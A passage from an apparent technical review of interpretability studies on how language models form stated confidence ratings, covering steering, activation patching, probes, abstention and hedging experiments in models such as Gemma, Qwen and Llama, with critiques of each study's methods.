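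However, the request may still have some influence on the activations at the newline. The prompt opens by announcing a question and an answer that the model gave before, which could already suggest that a judgment will follow. The model gave those answers in an earlier phase, where the prompt began with instructions about confidence. Because the text before the newline differs between the two runs, the activations there are not exact copies of those in the run that produced the answer. The experiment shows what a model stores before it reads the instruction to rate, in a prompt that presents an answer for review.

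### Interventions at the newline and the colon

Kumaran and colleagues intervened in four ways, and each time the effect appeared in earlier layers at the newline than at the colon.

| Intervention | Newline after the answer | Final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards high or low confidence | Strongest in layers 21–25 | Strongest in layers 30–35 |
| Restoring activations after corrupting the answer | Peak at layer 25 | Sharp rise after layer 30 |
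| Replacing activations with an average | Peak at layer 25 | Rise after layer 30 |
| Swapping activations between questions | Peak at layer 26 | Later than at the newline |

The researchers computed a steering direction by subtracting the mean activation of 25 "No chance" trials from that of 25 "Almost certain" trials. The model had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the direction does not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it raised the ratings on other questions, and subtracting it lowered them. Steering had no effect at the control token or at an earlier colon in the instructions. It worked at the last token of the answer, but the researchers set that position aside because it is part of the answer's content.

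To test whether the newline's activation is enough to support a rating, the researchers replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens (the vectors that enter the first layer) with averages from other trials. They did this on 200 questions for which the model had reported high confidence, and the ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the newline in layer 25 recovered 24.3 per cent of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token's activation recovered none. This shows that the newline's activation carries part of the information used for the rating. The recovery was probably limited because the corrupted answer still affected every other position. Restoring the colon's activation in late layers recovered nearly all of the lost confidence, as expected, because the model's output is computed directly from that position.

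Replacing the newline's activation with an average over high-confidence and low-confidence trials partially disrupted the ratings. So the model normally uses the information there but doesn't depend on it entirely.

The swaps test whether the interventions only cause general disruption. Kumaran and colleagues moved newline activations between trials of similar length, either from high to low confidence or between trials with similar confidence. Swaps across confidence levels shifted the rating towards the donor trial's rating, beyond the disruption caused by swaps within a level. This is good evidence that the newline carries information specific to confidence. But the donor trial had a different question as well as a different answer, so the information could be mostly about the question, such as how familiar its subject is. This possibility matters because there is also evidence that ratings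 hardly depend on the answer.

### The route to the rating

The model might still compute confidence at the final colon by attending to the question and answer. The researchers tested this by setting attention weights to zero. With the ten-class prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the whole question and answer changed about 10 per cent of ratings, no more than blocking its attention to the control token. But blocking its attention to the newline also had no more effect than the control. This prompt has more than a hundred tokens of instructions between the newline and the colon, and information about confidence could reach the colon through them.

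A much shorter prompt, asking for a digit from 0 to 9, left fewer such routes. Blocking the colon's attention to the newline changed about 21 per cent of ratings at the peak, in layers 30 to 36, compared with about 10 per cent for the control. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20 per cent at the peak, in layers 22 to 28. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer again had no more effect than the control. The order of the layers is consistent with information moving from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

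The difference between 21 and 10 per cent shows that the direct link from newline to colon matters, but most ratings stayed the same without it. In a further test with the ten-class prompt, blocking all attention to the answer's tokens changed 70 per cent of ratings. Letting only the newline attend to the answer reduced this to 40 per cent. The newline therefore relays much of the information used for the rating, and other tokens probably relay some of the rest.

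Kumaran and colleagues conclude that their results rule out just-in-time computation, but the results rule it out, or make it unlikely, only at the final colon. A model could still begin a new assessment at the instruction tokens, which can attend to both the request and the answer, and pass the result to the colon. The researchers describe retrieval as the dominant mechanism rather than the only one. They also caution that blocking attention in some layers does not remove information that moved between positions in earlier layers, so a null result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

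### What the newline adds to token probabilities

The state stored at the newline contains much information about the coming confidence rating that six measures of the answer's token probabilities lack. The researchers calculated the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, and also took the values for the first and last token. A linear model that combined all six measures explained 10 per cent of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the newline activations from layer 40 explained a further 38 per cent, which left about half of the variance unexplained.

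This 38 per cent measures how well activations predict the rating. Layer 40 is well past the layers where steering the newline had the most effect, so the activations that best predict the rating may not be the ones it depends on. Probes also recovered information about confidence at the control token, where the interventions had no effect. The figure does not show that the additional information is about correctness, either. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that the post-answer state is more closely related to whether the model will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is correct.

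Kumaran and colleagues also intervened at the colon just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. If the rating simply repeated the strength of the model's original choice, intervening there should have affected it, but steering, patching and ablation all had no effect. The researchers take this, along with the variance results, as evidence that stated confidence comes from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. That interpretation is reasonable for short answers, but the test covers only one position, and the model computes the probabilities of an answer's remaining tokens at later positions, within the answer.

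### Replications and limits

The newline played the same role when Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma for a number from 0 to 100, and when they used mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions. It also played that role in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, although steering had less effect there. In some of these tests, the ratings had little room to change. On the multiple-choice questions, for example, Gemma gave mostly high ratings, and swaps that should have raised low ratings worked better than swaps in the other direction.

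Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI, was a harder case because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Restoring or swapping the newline's activation changed its ratings, as it did in Gemma, but replacing that activation with an average had no more effect than the control. Probes showed that information about the coming rating built up during the reasoning and was about as strong at the last reasoning token as at the newline. The model could probably use the information from its reasoning when the newline's activation was averaged. So in a reasoning model, the newline's activation can be enough to shift a rating without being necessary to produce it.

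The experiments used only one wording per format, so paraphrasing the request or instructing the model to respond cautiously might engage a different mechanism. The researchers disclose that they all work for Google DeepMind, which leads Gemma's development. The results from Qwen and Magistral, which other companies developed, make it less likely that the finding is specific to Gemma.

Models do not seem to retrieve an existing state for every self-report. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied how eight models, including Gemma 3 27B, rated themselves on four affective states, such as happiness and interest. They trained a probe for each state and applied it to the model's response before the rating question and to the token from which the model began its rating. Among the model-state pairs with a clear positive association, the earlier probe score explained on average 2.0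 per cent of the variance in ratings, and the later score explained 13.6 per cent. Asking the rating question also moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of an ordinary reply. An unrelated question about the length of the last response moved it just as far.

The ratings thus mostly reflected activations computed after the question, even though the models could still access the earlier state. The comparison with confidence is imperfect because Martorell and Bianchi averaged the earlier probe score over a whole response, which could miss a state stored mainly at one token.

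### Evidence that ratings hardly depend on the answer

If a model stores an assessment of its answer and reports it on request, its confidence rating should change when the answer does. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, found that the rating mostly stays the same. They kept the question fixed, supplied different answers, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible ratings. For TriviaQA, they sampled up to 30 answers per question from the model, and for two multiple-choice tests, they used the options provided.

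They measured the difference between two distributions of ratings, P and Q, by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), with M = ½(P + Q).

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, when they share no ratings. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the divergences clustered near zero, with a long tail of larger values. Seo and colleagues counted any value up to 0.1 as near zero, a generous limit. If a model gives the top rating with probability 0.90 for one answer and 0.55 for another, and otherwise gives the same lower rating, the divergence is only 0.08. Some pairs they counted as similar may therefore have differed in ways a user would notice. Still, the concentration near zero suggests that the answer often made little difference to the ratings.

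Other results support the same conclusion. When Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with padding tokens, which carry no content, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B still gave mostly high ratings. With ordinary prompts, stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, as expected if ratings rarely vary with the answer. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56 for all three models on all three datasets.

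Seo and colleagues' analysis of attention is less persuasive than the divergences and the masking test. It used attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers to estimate how much each input token contributes to a later position. At the rating position, the answer scored lower than the question. But rollout can produce this pattern even if the rating depends entirely on the answer, because it traces the answer back to the question. Their version counts half of each layer's input as coming from attention and half as carried over from the same position. In a ten-layer model where the rating position attends only to the answer, and the answer and the question attend only to the question, it would assign 10/1024, or about 1 per cent, to the answer and about 99 per cent to the question.

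Seo and colleagues then trained the models to make their ratings depend more on the answer. They paired a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and rewarded the model for giving the two answers different distributions of ratings, with higher confidence in the correct one. The AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.53 to 0.77 in Gemma 2 9B and from 0.56 to 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B. Instructing the models to consider their answers had raised it only to 0.54 and 0.60, respectively. After training, the models also gave much lower ratings when the answer was masked. The models evidently had access to information about the answer, or could learn to extract it from a few thousand examples at most, but their default ratings made little use of it.

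### Whether both findings can hold

The two findings are largely compatible because they concern different things. Seo and colleagues measured how much ratings change when only the answer changes, while Kumaran and colleagues investigated which activations account for the differences in ratings that do occur. Kumaran and colleagues chose trials from the high and low ends of Gemma's scale and had only 221 low-confidence trials available for the swaps. A model could give nearly the same rating to most answers and still produce the remaining variation through activations at the newline.

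The stored state could also depend more on the question than on the answer. A model that recognises the subject of a question might store high confidence after any plausible answer. Its ratings would then differ between questions but be similar for different answers to the same question, and swapping the newline state between questions would still transfer them. Swapping it between two answers to the same question would test this. If the rating changed to match the answer the state came from, the state would have to contain something specific to that answer.

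Two results are harder to reconcile. Replacing the answer with average embeddings dropped Gemma 3 27B's ratings to the lowest class, whereas replacing it with padding left the ratings of Llama and Mistral high. The studies used different models and different prompts. Seo and colleagues used joint prompts, whereas Kumaran and colleagues put the answer inside the user's message and the request after it. Models are more confident in answers from their own turn, which could explain part of the gap. The type of corruption may also matter, since average embeddings could resemble a nonsensical answer, which would deserve a low rating, more than a missing one.

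Replacing one real answer with another avoids that problem. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two 3-billion-parameter models answer questions and then, in a separate step, rate their confidence from 0 to 99. Where a model had answered wrongly, they replaced its answer with the correct one and left every other token unchanged. They then measured how much this changed the gap between the model's average logits for high ratings and for low ones. The preference for high ratings fell sharply on some questions, rose on others, and hardly changed on others. The ratings therefore depended on the answer in many cases, but correcting the answer did not reliably raise them.

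Logits can also show changes that are hard to see in the probabilities of ratings. Suppose a model chooses between the ratings 9 and 5, and the logit for 9 is higher by 6 after one answer and by 4 after another. The probability of a 9 is then 0.998 after the first answer and 0.982 after the second, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two rating distributions is about 0.003. A model that almost always gives the top rating can therefore respond internally to the answer even when its ratings seem not to depend on the answer.

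Zhao and colleagues traced the inflated ratings to a small set of feed-forward layers and attention heads, mostly in the middle and late layers, that act at the final token of the prompt. Steering these components reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-3B's ratings on PopQA from 0.49 to 0.11. Since they intervened only at that token, they could not determine whether the components use a state stored earlier. Their results are compatible with both retrieval and new computation. A model might retrieve an assessment from the newline, then raise the rating as it prepares its output. Nearly constant ratings could therefore mean that the model stored little about its answer, or that its final layers kept some of the stored information from affecting the rating.

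## Does the state behind stated confidence track whether the answer is right?

The activations that follow an answer influence the model's confidence rating, but they may not represent the chance that the answer is right. They could instead represent a tendency to stand by the answer, right or wrong. A rating of 90 per cent might then be a poor guide to whether to trust the answer. Tracing a rating to a stored state is also not enough to show that it draws on the intrinsic signal, because that state may have little to do with correctness.

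### Predicting abstention and predicting correctness

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* tests these possibilities by having the model later decide whether to commit to its answer. Its sole author, Dharshan Kumaran, was also first author of the paper on the newline experiments. He used three separate prompts. In the first, the model answered a multiple-choice question. In the second, it saw the question and its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be right, either in one of ten categories or as a number from 0 to 100. In the third, it saw both again and either committed to the answer, which a fictitious user would then see, or abstained. The rating prompt did not mention the later option to abstain.

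Kumaran compared the ratings with the probability the model gave its chosen option in the first prompt. He calibrated this probability by temperature scaling, which divides the options' log-probabilities by a constant before the softmax. He fitted the constant on other questions. Four models answered questions from two tests without writing out any reasoning. One was a four-option version of SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and the other was MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question.

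For each measure of confidence, the decision–truth gap is

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

The AUROC for abstention is the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model committed to had higher confidence than a randomly chosen answer it withheld. A positive gap means the measure predicts the model's decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

| Test and model | Category rating | Numerical rating | Token probability |
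|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 31B | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 235B | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

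Category ratings had a positive gap in every row. Numerical ratings did too, except those from the two Gemma models on MMLU-Pro, where more than 98 per cent of Gemma 4's ratings were 100. Kumaran describes the gap for token probabilities as near zero or negative in seven of the eight rows, but the count is six by his own threshold of 0.05, because Gemma 3 and GPT-4o both had clear positive gaps on SimpleQA.

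Category ratings and token probabilities predicted abstention about equally well in six of the eight rows, with AUROCs within 0.03 of each other. Token probabilities had smaller gaps mainly because they predicted correctness better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for category ratings. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, token probabilities predicted both correctness (0.74 against 0.59) and abstention (0.84 against 0.71) better than category ratings did. Qwen's numerical ratings on SimpleQA fit the paper's title better. They had an AUROC of 0.88 for abstention and 0.63 for correctness, compared with 0.67 and 0.73 for token probabilities.

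Kumaran found a similar gap in four models that reason in writing before they answer. The gap for category ratings was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, with a median of 0.16. Token probabilities are a weaker baseline for these models because, after reasoning, they often assign nearly all the probability to one option. Ratings predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of the seven combinations where both were available.

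### What a threshold can explain

A positive gap can arise even if a rating is purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model's ratings are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the model abstains whenever its rating is below 0.6. The ratings then predict abstention with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.72, because even answers rated 0.9 are wrong one time in ten. The gap is 0.28, larger than any in the table.

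Kumaran considers a rival account of this kind. Let T be the model's evidence that its answer is right. In the rival account, stated confidence is

S = T + e,

where e is noise, and the model abstains when S is below a threshold. In the account he favours,

S = T + D,

where D is a component that affects commitment but is unrelated to correctness, and the model again abstains when S is low.

To distinguish the accounts, he uses token probability as a stand-in for T. He predicts each rating from the token probability by linear regression and keeps the residual, the part of the rating that the regression leaves unexplained. He expects the residual to predict neither outcome if it is noise, and only abstention if it is a commitment component.

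The residuals of category ratings, which token probability could not explain, predicted abstention for all four models on both tests, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but their median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. Adding the difficulty of the SimpleQA questions to the regression hardly changed the result for abstention. When Kumaran reversed the procedure, the part of token probability that category ratings could not explain predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). He concludes that stated confidence is largely a readout of "commit-readiness", the model's disposition to stand by its answer.

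This test doesn't separate the two accounts as cleanly as he claims. If the model abstains when T + e is low, a low value of e makes abstention more likely, so the noise predicts abstention too. Suppose T and e are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, and the model abstains on half of the questions. The AUROC of the residual for abstention is then

½ + (2/π) arcsin(r/√2) = 0.83,

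where r, the correlation between e and S, is 0.71. Its AUROC for correctness is 0.50. The rival account therefore predicts the pattern that Kumaran takes as evidence against it. This is unsurprising, because the two equations differ only in the name of their second term.

The results rule out noise that enters only as the model writes its rating as the explanation, because such noise would not carry over to a separate abstention prompt and so couldn't predict whether the model abstains. The ratings and the abstention decisions must share a component that token probabilities lack and that helps little in predicting correctness. This component might be a readiness to commit to an answer. It might also be a mistaken estimate of correctness, since a model that overestimates an answer will both rate it highly and stand by it. Announcing a penalty for wrong answers before asking for the rating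 could separate the two, because a readiness to commit should fall as the penalty rises, while an estimate of correctness should stay the same.

Kumaran also argues from cases in which the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, meaning that right answers tended to have lower residuals than wrong ones. Additional evidence of correctness could not cause this reversal, but ratings that cluster at the top of the scale can. If a model rates nearly every answer 100, subtracting a multiple of the token probability gives the lowest residuals to the answers with the highest token probabilities, which are the most likely to be right. This effect is clear in Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro, where the residuals had an AUROC of 0.215 for correctness. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.80, so reversing their ranking would give 0.20. Clustering probably also contributed to milder reversals,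 such as the AUROC of 0.41 for Gemma 4's category ratings on SimpleQA. It does not explain why residual ratings still predicted abstention, because it would tend to lower the AUROC for abstention too.

### Decision and correctness in the activations

Kumaran recorded activations just after the model answered SimpleQA questions, using a prompt that did not mention abstention. He trained one probe on them to predict whether the answer was right and another to predict whether the model would later abstain. In Gemma 4, the correctness probe levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.66, while the abstention probe reached 0.94; in Gemma 3, the figures were 0.64 and 0.95. Both kinds of rating and the token probability together predicted Gemma 4's decision to abstain with an AUROC of only about 0.82, so the activations contained information about the decision that these measures did not capture.

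The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 overstates how much more the state reflects commitment than correctness. The models always output the most likely token and the abstention instruction never changed, so the question and answer fully determined each decision to answer or abstain, and a good enough probe could in principle predict every one. Correctness also depends on facts that a model may not have learned, and if its activations clearly showed which answers were wrong, it would probably have given better ones.

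At the last token of the question, before the options, the decision probe in Gemma 4 reached only 0.68 and the correctness probe 0.53. Kumaran takes this as evidence that the information about the decision emerges largely after the model has committed to an answer. But the options also appear between the two positions, so some of the information could come from them.

In Gemma 4, the activations also formed two clusters along the decision probe's direction. The smaller cluster contained 15.7 per cent of trials, close to the abstention rate of 15.3 per cent, so the state after the answer may be more like a yes-or-no decision than a graded level of confidence. But if these trials include the ones used to train the probe, overfitting could explain part of the separation.

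The weights of the two probes were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01 in Gemma 4 and about −0.03 in Gemma 3. Perpendicular weights are weak evidence that two signals are unrelated, as the example with shared noise showed. There is also a simpler reason to expect them in Gemma 4. The model abstained on 14.1 per cent of its right answers and 16.9 per cent of its wrong ones, so correctness would do little to predict whether it abstained.

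Differences of means show more overlap. Kumaran computed one direction by subtracting the mean activation of the 100 trials with the lowest category ratings from that of the 100 with the highest, and a second in the same way from token probabilities. In layers 31 to 40 of Gemma 4, the cosine between the two directions was 0.35 to 0.48. In Gemma 3, it was about 0.80 at the layer where the decision was easiest to predict. These results don't conflict with the probe results, because the probes represent the decision and correctness, while these directions represent stated confidence and token probability. Stated confidence and token probability vary along similar directions just after the answer, especially in Gemma 3.

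Kumaran then tested whether the part specific to ratings can affect the decision. In Gemma 4, he removed from the rating direction w_S its component along the token-probability direction,

w = w_S − (w_S · u) u,

where u is the token-probability direction scaled to length 1. He added w, at 12 per cent of the activation's length, to the last token of the abstention prompt on 200 trials that he had not used to build it. Steering towards low confidence increased abstention, and steering towards high confidence reduced it slightly, perhaps because Gemma 4 seldom abstained anyway. The part of the token-probability direction perpendicular to the rating direction also shifted abstention. Kumaran did not repeat the test in Gemma 3, where the two original directions were too similar to separate usefully.

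The steering result is good evidence that a direction associated with ratings can influence abstention in Gemma 4. It is weaker evidence about the post-answer state itself, because Kumaran took the vector from that position but added it at another. He compared steering only with no steering, so testing random vectors of equal size would strengthen the case. High and low steering had opposite effects, though, which makes general disruption a less likely explanation. Although w is perpendicular to the token-probability direction, it could still contain information about correctness that token probabilities miss.

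### Confidence just before the answer

An earlier study with the same first author, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, examines the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. Each of the study's four phases uses multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA.

1. The model must choose one of four options. In a separate run, it sees its answer and rates its confidence in one of ten categories.
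2. The same questions have a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warns that some questions may have no correct option, although all of them do.
3. The researchers steer Gemma 3 27B towards high or low confidence as it decides whether to abstain.
4. The prompt tells the model to abstain if its confidence is below a given threshold, which the researchers vary.

For the second phase, the researchers fitted a logistic regression,

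P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty),

where σ is the logistic function, confidence comes from the first phase, and difficulty is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly (so a higher score means an easier question). The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence is −(β₀ + β_D × difficulty)/β_C. With β₀ = 4, β_C = −8 and β_D = 0, this threshold is 0.5. The chance of abstaining is 69 per cent at a confidence of 0.4 and 31 per cent at 0.6.

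Confidence affected abstention roughly ten times as much as the alternatives did, which included the question's meaning and how well retrieved text matched it. Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, even though it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

This result answers one objection to the study of commitment. In that study, the rating and abstention prompts begin almost identically and both show the model its earlier answer, so ratings may predict the decision better only because the two prompts are similar. In the four-phase study, the abstention prompt does not show the earlier answer, yet ratings still add information.

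The steering results are harder to interpret. For each question that the model answered correctly in the second phase, the researchers calculated the margin

m = (highest confidence in a real option) − (confidence in abstaining).

The steering vector was the mean activation of 25 high-margin trials minus that of 25 low-margin trials. Adding it made Gemma 3 abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. But the margin includes the probability of abstaining, so the vector partly represents abstention, the outcome it is supposed to explain.

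The researchers' mediation analysis, which estimates how steering has its effect, has a similar problem. They conclude that steering mainly moved probability from abstention to the real options and barely changed the rule that turns probabilities into a decision. But if a model picks its most likely option, moving enough probability changes the decision almost by definition.

The researchers also found that activations at the last token before the answer predicted both calibrated token probability and stated confidence. They describe the two measures as incomplete readouts of a richer internal representation. A probe can predict a rating from activations that don't help produce it, such as ones that reflect how familiar the question's subject is. This finding therefore need not conflict with the newline experiments, in which Kumaran and colleagues steered, patched and ablated the colon before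 a free-form answer without affecting the later rating.

The tasks also differ. In multiple choice, the model has seen all the options by the last prompt token, and the next token completes its answer, so it can do much of the assessment at that last prompt token. At the colon before a free-form answer, the model still has to generate most of the answer.

Steering at the token before the answer is expected to change abstention, because the model decides whether to abstain at that token. But the model produces its rating in another prompt, from a later position that can draw directly on the question and answer tokens. Intervening before a multiple-choice answer in the rating prompt would show whether the question format makes the difference.

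### Hedging and semantic uncertainty

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied doubt that models express in words in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. They asked models to answer in one sentence and hedge if unsure. Llama 3.1 70B scored how decisive each answer sounded, and the resulting uncertainty was averaged over several answers to each question. They compared this average with semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning.

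The direction for verbal uncertainty is the difference between the model's mean activations on the questions with the highest and lowest scores, taken at the last token of the question and scaled to length 1. The directions from three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA) were similar from the middle layers onwards. Adding the direction made the answers of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain.

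This direction may largely represent refusal. The judge gives refusals the highest uncertainty score, so they are likely to dominate the high-uncertainty group. But weaker steering can also make a model hedge. In one example, a model correctly named the Harlem River as the third river around Manhattan. With moderate steering, it said it was not certain but gave the same answer. With stronger steering, it said it could not verify the name.

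Verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy correlated to very different degrees across models and datasets:

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Some of the low correlations on PopQA come from how semantic entropy treats refusals. If a model refuses in all ten samples for a question, the responses all mean the same thing, so semantic entropy is zero even though verbal uncertainty is at its maximum. Llama 3.1 8B refused in every sample on 31 per cent of PopQA questions, compared with 1.4 per cent on TriviaQA. But refusals cannot explain all of the low correlations. On PopQA, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B had similar refusal rates (15.4 and 14.0 per cent) but correlations of 0.15 and 0.59.

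These are correlations between scores. Ji and colleagues did not compare the direction for verbal uncertainty with one for semantic entropy, so their results don't show whether verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy occupy different parts of the activation space.

Verbal uncertainty was somewhat informative about whether answers were right. In Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 0.49 on incorrect responses and 0.17 on correct ones. Adding it to semantic entropy improved hallucination detection, raising the AUROC on PopQA from 0.71 to 0.76. However, Ji and colleagues count refusals as free of hallucination, so verbal uncertainty could help by identifying refusals, without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones when the model does answer.

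The researchers then used the direction to make wording match semantic entropy. When their detector flagged a likely hallucination, they steered with a strength of

α = clip(semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty, 0, α_max),

so the model hedged more only if its wording was too confident for its semantic entropy. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4 to 22.3 per cent on average across the three datasets. Correct answers also fell slightly, from 48.5 to 46.4 per cent, while refusals rose from 19.1 to 27.9 per cent.

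Random vectors of the same strength also reduced confident wrong answers, so only part of the improvement was specific to the verbal-uncertainty direction. On TriviaQA, random vectors reduced confident wrong answers from 23.3 to 20.1 per cent, and the direction reduced them to 19.0 per cent. The difference was much larger on NQ-Open, where random vectors reduced them from 40.2 to 35.2 per cent and the direction reduced them to 26.2 per cent.

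The average correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy also rose, from 0.34 to 0.55. This is expected, because the researchers set the steering strength from semantic entropy. The increase shows that they could impose a link between the two, but not that the model makes this link by itself.

### How much the signals share

One could describe stated and intrinsic confidence in all three studies as "partly shared, differently weighted", meaning that both draw on the same evidence about the answer, but stated confidence gives less weight to that evidence and more to something else. In a weak sense, any two measures that correlate imperfectly seem to fit this description, even if noise alone causes the imperfect correlation. If half of the variance in each measure were random error, two readings of the same signal would correlate at only 0.5.

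*Reported Confidence* provides the best evidence for different weights. Token probabilities explained only 2 to 16 per cent of the variance in category ratings. Noise in the ratings could account for this, but it should also make them worse at predicting both correctness and abstention. Gemma 4's category ratings on SimpleQA were worse than token probabilities at predicting correctness (0.53 against 0.66) but much better at predicting abstention (0.80 against 0.62). Qwen's numerical ratings showed the same pattern. GPT-4o's category ratings on SimpleQA were worse at both, so noise remains a possible explanation for them.

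The description also fits *Causal Evidence*, where ratings and token probabilities each helped to predict abstention and one set of activations predicted both. The support is weaker for hedging. The moderate correlations on TriviaQA suggest that verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy have something in common, but two noisy measures of the same signal could also produce them. The near-zero correlations on PopQA are harder to attribute to noise, but refusals distort semantic entropy most on that dataset. Comparing the two measures only on questions the model attempts would be a fairer test of whether the evidence affects each measure differently.

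## Does asking for an answer and a rating together change how accuracy and stated confidence are represented?

Testing whether a joint prompt changes either signal requires running the same problems under prompts that ask for an answer, a rating, or both. Miao and Ungar did this in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, the source of the nearly perpendicular directions mentioned earlier. They claim that accuracy and stated confidence occupy separate directions in the activations, and that solving a problem disrupts the direction for stated confidence. Their evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second.

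### Three prompts for the same problems

Miao and Ungar used versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Most of their detailed results come from MATH, a set of competition problems, but they also used MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which test general knowledge and common misconceptions. Their MATH prompts were as follows.

| Prompt | Task | Last words of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Solve the problem step by step | The format for the answer |
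| Rate only | Rate the chance of solving it from 0 to 100, without solving it | "Confidence:" |
| Joint | Give the same rating first, then solve the problem step by step | The format for the answer |

For each question, they sampled 50 solutions and used the share that were correct as the model's accuracy. They call this share "gold calibration", although it measures accuracy. With 50 samples, its standard error is at most 7 percentage points. The share is a suitable target for a rating given before the model writes a solution, because both estimate the model's chance of solving the problem.

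They then trained ridge regression probes to predict accuracy and stated confidence from activations. On test questions, the probes reached an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence. The accuracy probe used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer.

Some of that information may come from the wording of the problems. The same may be true of the probes that Ghosh and colleagues trained to predict disagreement between samples. For Qwen2.5 7B on MATH, those probes had an AUROC at the best layer of 0.77 on the easier problems and 0.80 on the harder ones, while the classifier given only the words had 0.72 and 0.74.

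The cosine between the two probes' weights was below 0.04, about what random vectors would give. But the example with shared noise showed that two probes can share a signal even when their weights are perpendicular. Miao and Ungar recognise a related problem, that two concepts could overlap in dimensions that a single pair of weight vectors misses. They ran four further analyses to look for such an overlap.

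### Four tests for overlap

At each layer, Miao and Ungar compressed the activations to 200 dimensions, which kept more than 96 per cent of the variance. They fitted a probe for accuracy, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process until they had ten directions. They did the same for stated confidence, then compared the two ten-dimensional subspaces.

| Analysis | Result across layers |
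|---|---|
| Mean principal angle between the subspaces | 76.0° to 79.6°, against 79.1° ± 0.8° for random subspaces |
| Largest canonical correlation, using five directions for each concept | 0.40 at layer 6, and 0.23 to 0.36 at most layers |
| R² that remains after removing the other concept's subspace | 96 to 99 per cent for stated confidence, 72 to 96 per cent for accuracy |
| R² from the other concept's subspace alone | At most 0.056, and usually below 0.03 |

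The principal angles are weaker evidence of separation than Miao and Ungar suggest. They argue that the angles rule out correlated structure, but the lowest mean, 76.0 degrees, is almost four standard deviations below the random baseline. The mean can also be high when one pair of directions lies close together. The smallest angle between random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 200-dimensional space is about 67 degrees, but Miao and Ungar found a smallest angle of 56.8 degrees at layer 3, so the subspaces overlap more than expected by chance at that layer.

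The canonical correlations are more informative because they are calculated from scores instead of weights, so they would have revealed the correlation of 0.89 in the example with shared noise. The method finds the combination of accuracy directions and the combination of confidence directions whose scores correlate most strongly across questions. The highest correlation here was 0.40, so even the best-matched scores shared only 16 per cent of their variance.

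In the removal test, removing the accuracy directions barely changed how well stated confidence could be predicted, but removing the confidence directions reduced the R² for accuracy by up to 28 per cent. As a control, Miao and Ungar removed each concept's own ten directions, which reduced its R² to about zero. This confirms that those directions capture the relevant signal, but it does not show how much R² would fall after removing ten unrelated directions. Without that baseline, one cannot tell whether the 28 per cent loss is evidence of overlap.

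The last analysis measures how well the directions for one concept predict the other. An R² of 0.03 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, so the directions that best predict the rating contain little linear information about accuracy, and vice versa. Together with the canonical correlations, this is good evidence that these models represent accuracy and the rating largely separately before they answer.

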